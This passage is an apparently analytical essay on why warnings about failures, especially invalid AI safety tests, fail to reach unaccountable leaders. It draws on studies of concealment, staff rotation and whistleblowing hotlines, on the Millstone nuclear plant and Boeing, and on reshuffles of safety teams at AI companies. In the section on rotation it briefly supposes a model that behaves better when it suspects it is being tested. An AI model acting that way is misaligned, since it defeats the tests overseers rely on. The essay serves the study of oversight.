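An unaccountable leader fits the mechanism's assumptions rather well, although the mechanism does not depend on whether the leader can be removed. No board's opinion counts, so staff are judged only against the leader's opinion. They have often had years to learn it, and when a chief executive announces a release date, they can infer what the tests are expected to show. We should therefore expect more conformity under such a leader, even a kind one. Because the mechanism does not depend on fear, protecting staff from retaliation would not stop it. It would help more if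 the leader spoke last and if somebody later checked the estimates against what happened.

### Warnings that end the project

After a run of box-office failures, the film producer Samuel Goldwyn told his staff to say exactly what was wrong with him and MGM, "even if it means losing your job". *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) opens with this remark and then works out what a leader would have to offer staff instead.

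In their model, the leader cannot see how hard an employee works on a project. Partway through, the employee privately learns the project's chance of success, x, and can warn the leader, who can then cancel the project. An employee who keeps quiet can expect x × b on average, where b is the bonus for a successful project. If a warning earns nothing, the employee keeps quiet however bad the prospects are, because even a 5 percent chance of the bonus is better than none.

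To hear about every project whose chance of success is below some cutoff z, the leader must therefore pay a bonus of z × b for a warning, where b is the bonus for success. If success earns 100 and the cutoff is 0.4, a warning must earn 40. An employee who thinks the project has a 30 percent chance will give a warning, because 40 is more than the 30 they can expect from continuing, and one who thinks it has a 60 percent chance will carry on.

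This is expensive for the leader. People who can collect 40 without succeeding have less reason to work hard, so the bonus for success has to rise too. Cancelling a project also removes evidence of how well people did their jobs, since nobody finds out how it would have ended. Levitt and Snyder show that the leader does best by promising to let some losing projects run. If success would bring in 30 and failure would cost 30, a project with a 50 percent chance of success breaks even. The best cutoff is lower, so a project with a 45 percent chance might continue at an expected loss of 3.

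Getting warnings from staff costs the leader nothing extra if the leader's response does not affect the project's outcome. For example, a leader who hears that a product may fail could license a rival technology as a backup and let the team finish. The team's work still gets a fair test, so its members have no reason to hide their doubts.

The promise to spare some projects is hard to keep, because once the leader has heard the warning, they are tempted to cancel everything that looks likely to lose money. Staff foresee this, and Levitt and Snyder find that a leader who cannot make a binding promise is sometimes better off not asking for early warnings. Leaders can bind themselves by handing the decision to the team, or by being too busy to interfere.

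A leader whom nobody can overrule will struggle to encourage warnings by delegating decisions or promising rewards, because that leader can take back a delegated decision or withhold a promised promotion. Levitt and Snyder assume that a contract guarantees the reward, so their model probably understates the difficulty. If they are right, staff under an unaccountable leader will warn late, when the failure is about to become obvious anyway.

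Whether a warning is weakened also depends on who gives it. Levitt and Snyder point out that independent auditors have no incentive to hide bad news, because they did not cause it, although an auditor who has missed a fraud does have an incentive to hide it. The engineer did not run the faulty test, but her manager signed off the results, so he is the person in the chain most likely to weaken her warning.

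### Leaders whose denial spreads

Both of these explanations assume that managers know the truth and soften it. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) considers people who stop believing it. Everyone in a group receives the same bad news about a joint project. Each person can accept it and stop investing effort, or explain it away and carry on. Denial leads to mistakes but lets people feel hopeful in the meantime.

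Colleagues' behaviour affects how painful it is to accept bad news. If carrying on makes a failing venture worse, every colleague in denial adds to the eventual damage, which makes the facts more painful to face and gives each person more reason to ignore them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect reverses where persistence helps everybody even in bad times, as in a sports team, because other people's optimism improves one's own prospects and makes bad news easier to accept.

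The mathematics gives a condition under which the same group, with the same news, could settle into either realism or denial:

(1 − q) × (H − L) < d × (−L)

Here q is the prior probability of good news, H and L are what the project is worth after good and bad news, and d is the share of each person's payoff that depends on other people's actions. If a venture is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and the chance of good news is 90 percent, the left side is 2 and the right side is 10 × d. Both outcomes are then possible if d exceeds 20 percent and people value hope neither too little nor too much. The groups most at risk are therefore those with a likely large gain, an unlikely disaster, and members whose payoffs depend heavily on one another.

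In a hierarchy, leaders mostly influence staff rather than the other way round. Staff lose their jobs if the leader presses on with a doomed plan, while the leader loses little if staff work harder than the prospects justify. In the clearest case Bénabou analyses, the leader's temperament determines whether the leader faces facts, and staff adopt the same attitude, whether it is realism or denial. They follow the leader most closely when they have few ways to escape the consequences of the leader's mistakes.

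Bénabou cites some suggestive cases of self-deception among employees. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares. Most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point. Inertia could explain why they kept their shares, but not why middle managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. These managers seem to have believed in what they were selling. Still, when Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied this kind of self-deception across a whole company.

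A leader's attitude probably matters even more when the leader cannot be removed, because staff have no prospect of a more realistic successor. If such a leader is realistic, staff may become unusually realistic too. If the leader is in denial, staff may sincerely assure an assessor in private interviews that all is well, whereas yes-men and frightened project managers might admit their doubts. Bénabou proposes protecting dissenters in advance, because once bad news arrives, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brings it.

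### What a Chinese prefecture left out

Governments offer the best evidence on this, because rulers whom nobody can vote out are common and their archives sometimes leak. In December 2014 somebody published emails from the Communist Party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south central China. The department's job included collecting complaints that citizens posted online and reporting them to the province, the next level up. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, realised that the archive held both the complaints the department considered important and the subset it passed on to the province.

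Of the 1,412 complaints examined from January to November 2014, the department had sent 590 (42 percent) to provincial leaders. The share depended on whom the complaint accused.

| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 22% |
| Counties where its leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 50% |

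Pan and Chen checked whether the department was simply selecting the most important complaints. They controlled for how common the subject was, how many people it affected, how angry the complaint sounded and whether the province was responsible for the matter. A complaint accusing the prefecture was still about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up. The evidence that officials protected their friends in the counties is weaker, because with the same controls that difference is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

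The department sent up a steady stream of real grievances, which made it look diligent, and left out the damaging ones, so it hardly needed to falsify anything. It had a motive to protect the prefecture's leaders, because they decided whether its head was promoted and the provincial propaganda office did not. As far as Pan and Chen could tell, the omissions did the leaders no harm. By the end of 2016, none of the prefecture's officials had been caught up in the national anti-corruption campaign, and its party secretary had been promoted.

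This evidence comes from one prefecture, and Pan and Chen could not observe phone calls or conversations. Most of the complaints stayed on public websites that the prefecture could not censor, so provincial leaders could have found them. Pan and Chen think a senior official without the means to monitor subordinates may prefer not to look, and to plead innocence if a scandal breaks.

Officials elsewhere in China seem to care a good deal about what their superiors hear. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2014) sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third responded to an ordinary request, and more responded when the writer threatened to complain to a higher level. A separate route for complaints can therefore change how officials behave even before anyone uses it.

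### Growth figures, grain and Saddam Hussein's officers

Pan and Chen could compare two sets of documents, but researchers studying national statistics need an outside measure of the truth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite measurements of light at night, which usually increases with economic growth and which officials cannot easily fake. Across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The estimates suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

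Martinez controlled for many of the differences in what autocracies produce that could explain the gap. Its timing also points to manipulation. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the gap widened in years of low growth, before elections and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. Using the same kind of satellite data, Ho Fai Chan and colleagues found that democratic governments also over-report growth, and that their popularity tends to rise afterwards.

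Governments published these figures, and a dictator may have ordered the exaggeration while knowing the true number, so they are weaker evidence of what reaches the top than the Chinese emails are. But statisticians have had reason to be careful about unwelcome numbers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's study, the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because of what they had found.

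During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, provincial officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on those claims, and tens of millions of people starved. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who stood to gain more from their next promotion. Provinces under alternate members gave up about 3 percent more of their grain in excess of the normal level, and their excess death rate was about 1.1 per thousand higher. Political rank accounted for some 17 percent of excess deaths.

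Kung and Chen inferred what officials were trying to achieve from the grain those officials delivered. Their result is still important because it concerns ambition. Fear was clearly present too. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao Zedong, who circulated the letter and purged him. But fear of Mao was common to all the provinces, while their leaders differed in how much they stood to gain from pleasing him.

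After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American researchers led by Kevin Woods studied captured documents and recordings and interviewed dozens of Saddam Hussein's senior officers and ministers. They described subordinates who routinely told Saddam what he wanted to hear. According to one official, the heads of the weapons industry were so afraid of him that they promised weapons they knew they could not build, then faked plans and designs when he asked about progress. In 1982, during the war with Iran, Saddam had reportedly asked his ministers for candid advice and had the health minister killed for suggesting that he step aside temporarily.

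The interviews call for some caution because the witnesses had lost a war, some were in American custody, and it suited them to say that nobody could have told Saddam the truth. The documents are better evidence because they were written for Saddam by people who did not expect historians to read them.

### Why a secure leader might want the truth

All these rulers were hard to remove, but that may not be why they heard so little. A secure leader has less to lose from bad news, and Admiral Rickover, for example, insisted on hearing it. Security also helps with the problem Levitt and Snyder raise about getting staff to trust promises. A leader who expects to stay for twenty years can earn a reputation for rewarding people who warn early, while staff have less reason to trust a promise from a chief executive who may leave within months.

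Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin developed a related argument in 2009 to explain why some dictators tolerate a fairly free press. In their model, a dictator depends on officials to run the country but cannot see whether they are doing it well. Journalists can, so a free press lets the dictator reward good officials and punish bad ones. It also lets citizens learn how badly the dictator is governing, which might lead them to protest. A dictator without oil needs competent officials, but one with plenty of oil can stay rich without them and has little reason to take that risk. The economists compared countries over time and found that media were less free where oil was more plentiful, especially in non-democracies.

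Chinese practice partly fits this. According to Pan and Chen, the central government has built apps through which citizens can report corruption directly, and its inspectors make surprise visits to local governments. Other researchers they cite found that posts on the social network Weibo naming corrupt officials predicted later charges.

Saddam listened more when military defeat forced him to. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, describes in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) how he gave his professional officers more freedom after serious defeats by Iran in 1986, and how his army then fought much better. He was no easier to remove by lawful means than before, but being poorly informed had become more dangerous to him than having competent generals.

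These cases make it hard to argue that unaccountable leaders always end up uninformed. In each case, though, the leader needed the information for their own purposes. A ruler without oil wants to know which governors are failing, because failing governors make the ruler poorer. The ruler has much less use for news of their own mistakes. Similarly, a secure chief executive may build excellent channels for reporting product faults that drive customers away, but have none for reporting that a safety test was invalid if the model sells well regardless.

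### How much of this applies to companies

Staff at an AI developer can resign, and they will not be shot for reporting a disappointing number. The Iraqi and Soviet cases are therefore a poor guide to how much a company's staff will conceal. The Chinese prefecture is a better guide because its officials were mainly protecting their careers, and they did so by omitting information.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that yes-men are a problem of government, because firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while states face no comparable pressure. Block gives no data, but the argument is surely partly right where mistakes reduce sales. It is much less persuasive where the harm falls on other people. A company that releases a dangerous model after a faulty test may lose nothing for years, while a competitor that stops to rerun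 its tests may lose customers at once.

The freedom to quit does not stop employees from hiding bad news. Levitt and Snyder show that their results stay the same if employees can quit partway through and earn their usual wage elsewhere. An employee who wants the bonus for success still has a reason to conceal problems, because resigning does not bring the bonus. Quitting also removes the people most worried about a failure, who were presumably the most likely to pass a warning on intact.

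Bénabou's account implies that the ability to leave should matter more, because denial spreads best among people who cannot escape its consequences. An engineer with savings and three job offers has less reason to deny that the plan is failing. But unvested shares and a small number of possible employers tie staff at AI developers to their company's fortunes. Enron's employees could have sold their shares, but most did not. It is reasonable to expect less collective denial at a company than in a closed state, and more at a company whose staff hold most of their wealth in its shares than at one that pays in cash.

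Pan and Chen's method transfers to developers better than any of their numbers do. An assessor with access to a developer's records can list the problems its safety team logged over a year, note whose decisions each one called into question, and check which of them appeared in the summaries the chief executive received. Summaries have to leave things out, so the assessor should compare problems of similar seriousness. If half of those blamed on outside suppliers reached the chief executive, but only a fifth of those that reflected badly on senior managers did, somebody is filtering problems by whom the news would hurt. The assessor should also compare the wording at each level, because a problem that the engineer called invalid testing may appear in the final summary as routine follow-up.

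## Allowing for changes of leaders and safety managers

An assessor who traces warnings up through a company learns how its current managers treat bad news, but some of those managers will soon leave. Turnover can expose an old failure or hide it, depending largely on who leaves and who replaces them.

| Who changes | How this can reveal failures | How this can hide them |
|---|---|---|
| The top leader | The new leader did not cause the old mistakes and can blame the old leader for them | Staff no longer know whether bad news is welcome |
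| Staff and managers who rotate on a timetable | People own up before a successor finds the fault | People take less care over work whose results will appear after they have moved |
| The manager who receives safety reports | A replacement may act on reports that the last manager ignored | Nobody takes over the open reports |
| Employees who know about a failure | They may speak more freely outside | Nobody left inside knows enough to raise it |

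### Loan officers who expected a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a group of small and medium-sized firms, and every month rated how likely each firm was to repay, with 1 as the safest rating. Officers were reporting on their own work, because a firm in trouble suggested that its officer had lent unwisely.

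The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. In any month of the first two and a half years, the chance of a handover was below 5 percent. But of the assignments that lasted 34 months, 58 percent ended within the next three months. The timing depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was doing, and officers could anticipate it.

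The economists had to separate changes in the officers' candour from changes in the firms. The typical borrower used seven banks, and Argentina's central bank kept all the banks' ratings, so the economists could compare each officer's rating of a firm with other banks' ratings of it in the same month.

By the end of the second year, the officers' ratings had become too favourable and almost useless. After controlling for other banks' ratings, the economists found that firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. A year later, with a handover close, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. Officers had apparently known which firms were in trouble and had now begun to report it. Their candour affected decisions, as the bank's lending also followed the ratings more closely that year. A computer-generated rating that officers could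 not influence did not show this pattern. Expecting a successor was enough to make officers more candid, since those who ended up keeping their firms had become just as candid as those who lost them.

The officers' careers suggest why. One who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem, the penalty was at least twice as large, and four or five times as large on some estimates. The successor faced no penalty for bad news in the first six months. These figures come from a draft, but the published version, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), also concludes that officers are penalised more when a successor exposes a problem than when they report it themselves.

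Rotation did not change how the oldest quarter of the officers rated their firms, probably because they had established reputations that one bad loan could not damage much. If the same is true elsewhere, rotation will increase candour least among the most senior people.

### When nobody can check the work

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation did harm at a state-owned bank in India. Its officers also moved after about three years, but they lent to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes. An officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest and had friends who would help in a bad year, and nobody could check that judgement afterwards. The farmer repaid the whole loan in one payment after 12 months, often to a different officer.

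Loans that officers made in the last six months of their expected term were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier loans, and loans from the final month were 22 percent more likely. Bhowal and colleagues think outgoing officers chose borrowers less carefully because the bank could not tell whether they or their successors were to blame for a default. Loans that officers had expected to hand over but kept also did worse, which disruption at the handover cannot easily explain.

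The Argentine study measured how honest reports were, while the Indian study measured how well loans turned out, so a bank could in principle get candid reports about careless lending. But the Indian bank also had one reliable record, which showed whether a farmer had defaulted before. Officers near the end of their term were less likely to lend to past defaulters, presumably because a successor could check it. Whether rotation helps therefore seems to depend on what a successor can verify.

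The fault in the engineer's grading script is easy to verify, since anyone who has the script and the model's stored answers can grade them again. A safety manager who expects a successor to have both has a reason to admit the mistake now. But if a researcher warns the manager that a model seems to behave better when it suspects a test, and the manager ignores this, a successor may never be able to show that the warning was sound. An AI developer that wants to rotate its safety managers should first make sure that it keeps test scripts, raw answers and a dated record of who received each warning, because without these it will lose expertise through rotation and gain little candour.

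### New chief executives and old losses

New chief executives can admit old losses more easily than the people who caused them. Susan Pourciau, an accounting researcher, found in 1993 that after an unexpected change of chief executive, the newcomers recorded large write-offs and lowered reported earnings in the year they arrived, then raised them the year after. Michael Weisbach found in 1995 that companies were more likely to sell an unsuccessful acquisition around the time they changed chief executive.

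Pourciau's pattern could also come from a kind of manipulation that accountants call taking a "big bath". Suppose the true loss is 60 and the newcomer writes off 100. Investors blame the predecessor for all of it, and the extra 40 can return the next year as profit, for which the newcomer takes the credit. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Sunbeam, an American appliance maker, did this after Al Dunlap took over in 1996, creating excessive reserves in his first year and using them to inflate the next year's record profit. Dunlap settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

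Boards also tend to replace leaders when things are going badly, so a newcomer may have more real losses to report. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman concluded in 1993 that poor performance explained most of the changes in spending and accounting they saw around a change of chief executive.

A new head of safety who declares half of her predecessor's tests invalid may be right, or she may want a low starting point so that she can show progress. An assessor can ask for evidence from before she took over, since some staff probably complained at the time if the tests were bad. Her previous job also matters, because a deputy who signed the old results before being promoted has as much to hide as her predecessor.

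### A leader who expects no successor

The Argentine officers' choice can be written as a rule. A manager who cares only about his or her career admits a failure if

r × s × k > 1

Here r is the chance that a successor takes over while the failure still matters, s is the chance that the successor finds and reports it, and k is how many times worse it is for the manager to be exposed than to own up. The manager owns up if r × s × k is more than 1. If r is 0.58, s is 0.5 and k is 4, the product is 1.16 and the manager owns up. If r falls to 0.1, the product is 0.2 and the manager keeps quiet.

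For a founder who expects to run the company for life, r is close to zero, so the product is too, and heavier penalties for concealment, which raise k, make almost no difference. The founder may still fear exposure by a court, a journalist or an accident, but has no reason to fear what a successor will find in the files.

In most companies, an employee who is afraid to tell the chief executive about a failure can wait for a successor. Under a leader like Elon Musk, whom nobody can remove from SpaceX without his agreement, that wait could last decades.

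On the other hand, leaders who expect to stay will have to live with the results of careless work, unlike an Indian loan officer in his final month. Such leaders may therefore take more care to prevent failures that would hurt the company later, but be less willing to admit those they have already caused.

A company can partly make up for the lack of a successor by having an outside reviewer reopen a sample of the leader's past safety decisions every year. The reviewer would have access to the original evidence and report to someone the leader did not appoint. The company can also rotate the managers below the leader, but this helps only if the new managers benefit from exposing old faults. A new safety manager may have little to gain from exposing a faulty test that the leader approved, because doing so would embarrass the leader.

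### How Millstone's regulator decided that staff would speak

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company changed the managers of its Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut under pressure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could keep the plant closed. By the end of March 1996 the company had shut all three reactors, two of them because of faults in safety equipment. In June the NRC ruled that they could not restart without its permission.

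Managers had long known that staff were afraid to report problems. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) lists findings that had recurred in the company's own reviews since 1991, including that management "tended to punish rather than reward employees who raised safety concerns". Employees believed that managers who had discriminated against colleagues were not properly disciplined. Employees took an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC.

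The order, dated 24 October 1996, required the company to produce a plan for handling staff concerns and preventing retaliation before it restarted any reactor. The company also had to pay for an independent overseer approved by the NRC. The overseer's staff had free access to the site but could not check activities they had worked on. They had to send their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so managers could not soften them first.

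New managers took over in late 1996. In *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, Carroll and Hatakenaka describe the "deeply fractured culture" that the new chief executive for nuclear power found, and say the regulator's intervention helped change it. The company enlarged its employee concerns programme from three or four full-time staff to about 25.

The new managers still made mistakes. In the summer of 1997 the company took action against two contractors, then decided it had been wrong and reversed it. It then created a board to review every proposed reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal, checking whether it was retaliatory or might discourage colleagues from raising concerns. Reviewing these actions in advance is sensible because reinstating someone months later does not undo the dismissal's effect on colleagues.

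The company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that the concerns programme worked when managers failed to resolve them, and that managers could find and fix problems in departments where people were afraid. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, set out the evidence for the NRC's commissioners. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, had interviewed 239 workers in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every department. Of the people it contacted about the concerns programme, it found that 88 percent would use the programme again.

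The company received 96 concerns in 1996 and 199 in 1997, and found about 55 percent justified each year. It is a good sign that reports doubled without a larger share being unjustified. Allegations to the NRC barely changed, from 71 to 74, though the 1997 figure was the highest for any American nuclear site. Callan did not take this as a sign of failure, because staff were now taking far more concerns to the company than to the regulator.

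The number of departments on the company's list of trouble spots had fallen from 33 to nine, but NRC staff noticed that the company had changed its rule for adding new ones, so the drop was not evidence of improvement. The interviews were also weak evidence. Workers knew that the plant, and presumably their jobs, depended on their answers, so even those who were afraid to speak up had a reason to say they would.

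The commissioners allowed one reactor to restart in June 1998 but kept the overseer in place. In August the company moved the vice-president responsible for the concerns programme to another job, and was also planning to reorganise the whole site. The NRC's inspectors put both changes on a list of eight risks and came back in October to check them. They found little difference under the new vice-president. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999) then recommended ending the oversight but warned that there was "still some fragility" in the programmes. A commissioner who voted to end it gave the company's plans for further outside audits as one reason, according to the NRC's voting record (1999).

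That same January, the regulator's chairman appointed a judge to lead a review of 1996 dismissals at Millstone, as the NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced. The NRC's inspector general had questioned how the agency itself handled complaints about the dismissals.

Millstone's reporting route outlasted both the people who built it and the company that owned the plant at the time. In 2021 an executive of Dominion Energy, the plant's later owner, said employees could still report concerns outside the normal management chain, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021). An executive's assurance is weak evidence that people use the route, but it suggests that a route can survive a change of leaders if a regulator expects it to.

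### Exit and voice at OpenAI

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation in decline. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. In Hirschman's example, the Nigerian railway's most demanding customers switched to lorries. Because the government covered the railway's losses, neither their departure nor their complaints put pressure on it to improve.

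Hirschman later saw that exit can also strengthen voice. For decades, discontented East Germans had been leaving for the West, which weakened protest at home. In 1989 so many left at once that those who remained protested in the streets.

Both effects appeared at OpenAI in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in the same week. They had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman the previous November, gave no such warning and said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

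Leike said publicly that the team lacked resources, but not which tests or models worried him. Still, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the two departures spurred other former employees to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already left, was more specific. He said Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing when it found out. Microsoft disputed this when the article appeared.

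The two people who left had enough standing to argue with Altman. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team within days and moved its members to other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over alignment research, but he left for Anthropic that August. An employee who had brought Leike a concern in April that was still unresolved would have had to explain it to Schulman in May and to somebody else by the autumn. OpenAI has not said publicly what happened to such concerns.

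Whether a departure helps depends a good deal on what the person can tell outsiders and who remains. If the engineer resigns over the grading script, her confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling outsiders about the fault. If she was the only person who understood it, there may be nobody left to warn the company either.

### Who inherits the open concerns

OpenAI reorganised its safety work again in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left after about two years in the role. Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

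Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the aim was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This could well help, because a safety team that joins a project early can fix a test before anyone announces a release date. But Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and safety, so a warning that stops a model may also count against her results. Staff need someone else to go to when those two duties conflict.

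In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied it, but Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree on much of the arrangement. Different senior researchers now handle different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

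Who is responsible for a problem matters more to someone reporting a failure than whether the team still exists. The engineer could take her pathogen test to whoever leads on biological risks. But if the same script had also graded the cyberattack tests, two leaders would each have part of the problem, and Jain might be the first person able to see all of it. Jain had been in the job for only a few weeks, and several people whom staff might have consulted had left in that time. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the company's ethics chief, its chief futurist and Heidecke as recent departures, and says that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

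Less public information is available about xAI. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had worked on its safety team were leaving, including the head of product safety. None of them gave a reason. At the time, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, were making sexualised images of real people, so staff had a serious failure to report. The following month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organisation at the company. If that was right, employees had no obvious person to raise concerns with except Musk.

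Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that built its generative AI products. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in the department that reviewed products for risks, saying that automated systems could now do more of the work. Even if software applies the checklist, somebody still has to follow up on any concerns that the departing reviewers had not resolved.

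In 2024, Google DeepMind formed an AI safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor. Google then moved its responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. Combining the safety work gave staff a clearer place to take a concern. The same objection applies as at OpenAI, though, because these teams work for the organisation whose models they may want to delay.

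Organisation charts do not show whether a concern was still being followed up after any of these moves. An assessor with access could take the list of open safety concerns from the day before a reorganisation and look each one up two months later, roughly the interval that the NRC's inspectors left at Millstone. Each concern should have a named owner who has spoken to the person who raised it. If the person who raised it has left, the assessor should telephone them, because they may be the only one who can tell whether the company fixed the problem or merely closed the entry.

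## Measuring how many failures go unreported

A list of open concerns contains only what somebody chose to report. If staff at an AI developer filed four reports about safety tests last year, they may have known of four faults and reported them all, or known of 80 and kept quiet about 76. As in Edmondson's hospital study, nobody can tell which from the count alone. A leader will prefer to believe that staff reported everything, and nobody can make an unaccountable leader check whether they did.

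An assessor therefore needs several figures that go wrong in different ways.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff, by subject | Whether people use the system, and for what | A scare or a publicity campaign can raise it |
| Share made anonymously | Whether people trust the company with their names | It falls if the most frightened people stop reporting altogether |
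| Share upheld | Whether reports have substance | It depends on who investigates them |
| Time to resolution | Whether reports lead to anything | Closing a report without fixing the fault shortens it |
| Share of failures found by other means that staff had known of | How much staff keep to themselves | It needs an outside search and candid interviews |

The company can produce the first four from its own records, but they need checking. If investigators uphold few reports, most may be unfounded, or the investigators may be protecting the chief executive. An outsider can reinvestigate a sample of the rejected reports to find out which. An average time to resolution can hide a serious report that has been open for a year, so it helps to ask for the oldest open report too.

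The last measure comes closest to what the assessor wants to know. Suppose an outside reviewer re-examines a year of safety tests and finds 20 faults. In private interviews, staff say they knew about 15 of these, and the records contain reports of six. Staff reported 40 percent of the faults they knew about. The other five faults are a problem of detection, so they don't count towards this rate. If the company received 24 valid reports that year, staff probably knew of about 60 faults in all (24 / 0.4).

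This estimate is rough. With only 15 known faults, the true reporting rate could be from 16 to 68 percent, which puts the total between about 35 and 150. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer is as likely to find an unreported fault as a reported one. If managers have buried the evidence of the most embarrassing faults, the reviewer will miss those and the estimate will be too low.

### Two million hotline reports

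Companies whose hotlines receive more reports tend to have fewer government fines and serious lawsuits later, and the sums involved tend to be smaller. Stubben and Welch (2020) found this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* by analysing nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotlines.

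In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers gave some figures from an earlier draft that covered just over 900 companies. They compared companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one whose hotline was busier than those of five-sixths of the others. The company with the busier hotline had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9 percent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less. Staff at companies with busy hotlines did not report more to regulators.

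The result is decent evidence against treating a high count as bad news, because companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits if the number of reports just followed the number of problems. It is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since a well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. Stubben and Welch could not read the text of the reports, so they could not trace any report to a problem that management then fixed. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of failures that harm nobody able to sue.

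In the draft, companies used their hotlines less if they scored high on an "entrenchment" index, which counts the legal provisions that protect managers from shareholders. Staff at these companies may have expected less from a report, or their managers may not have bothered to promote the hotline. Companies that showed more signs of managing their reported earnings also used their hotlines less.

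The total number of reports can hide a lack of reports on a particular subject. About 55 percent of these reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1 percent concerned workplace safety and 0.7 percent concerned accounting. Yet American law had required listed companies to set up these systems because of accounting scandals. An AI developer could similarly receive many complaints about managers and none about its safety tests, and its total would still look healthy.

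### What managers and staff believed at Boeing

Comparing what managers and staff believe about reporting can reveal underreporting that records don't show. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, the US Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, ran seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else. Managers could cite procedures and a reporting system, but people the panel interviewed doubted that the system would protect them from retaliation.

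Some of those people were Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to make them more independent. The panel thought this was an improvement, but found that managers could still punish the engineers through their pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first.

After a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight in January 2024, Boeing said that reports through its internal system, Speak Up, had risen by more than 500 percent on the previous year. Boeing treated the rise as a sign of growing trust. That may be right, but staff may also have reported more because they had just seen a near-disaster on the news and Boeing was urging them to report. In interviews that accident investigators released that August, factory workers still described pressure to work too fast.

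An assessor can measure the same gap at an AI developer by asking everyone whether a person could safely report that a test was invalid, and asking managers to predict how their staff will answer. If managers predict that 90 percent of staff will say yes and only 50 percent do, the managers are badly informed about how safe their staff think reporting is. However, the staff who are most afraid may not answer honestly.

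### A survey in which a "yes" proves nothing

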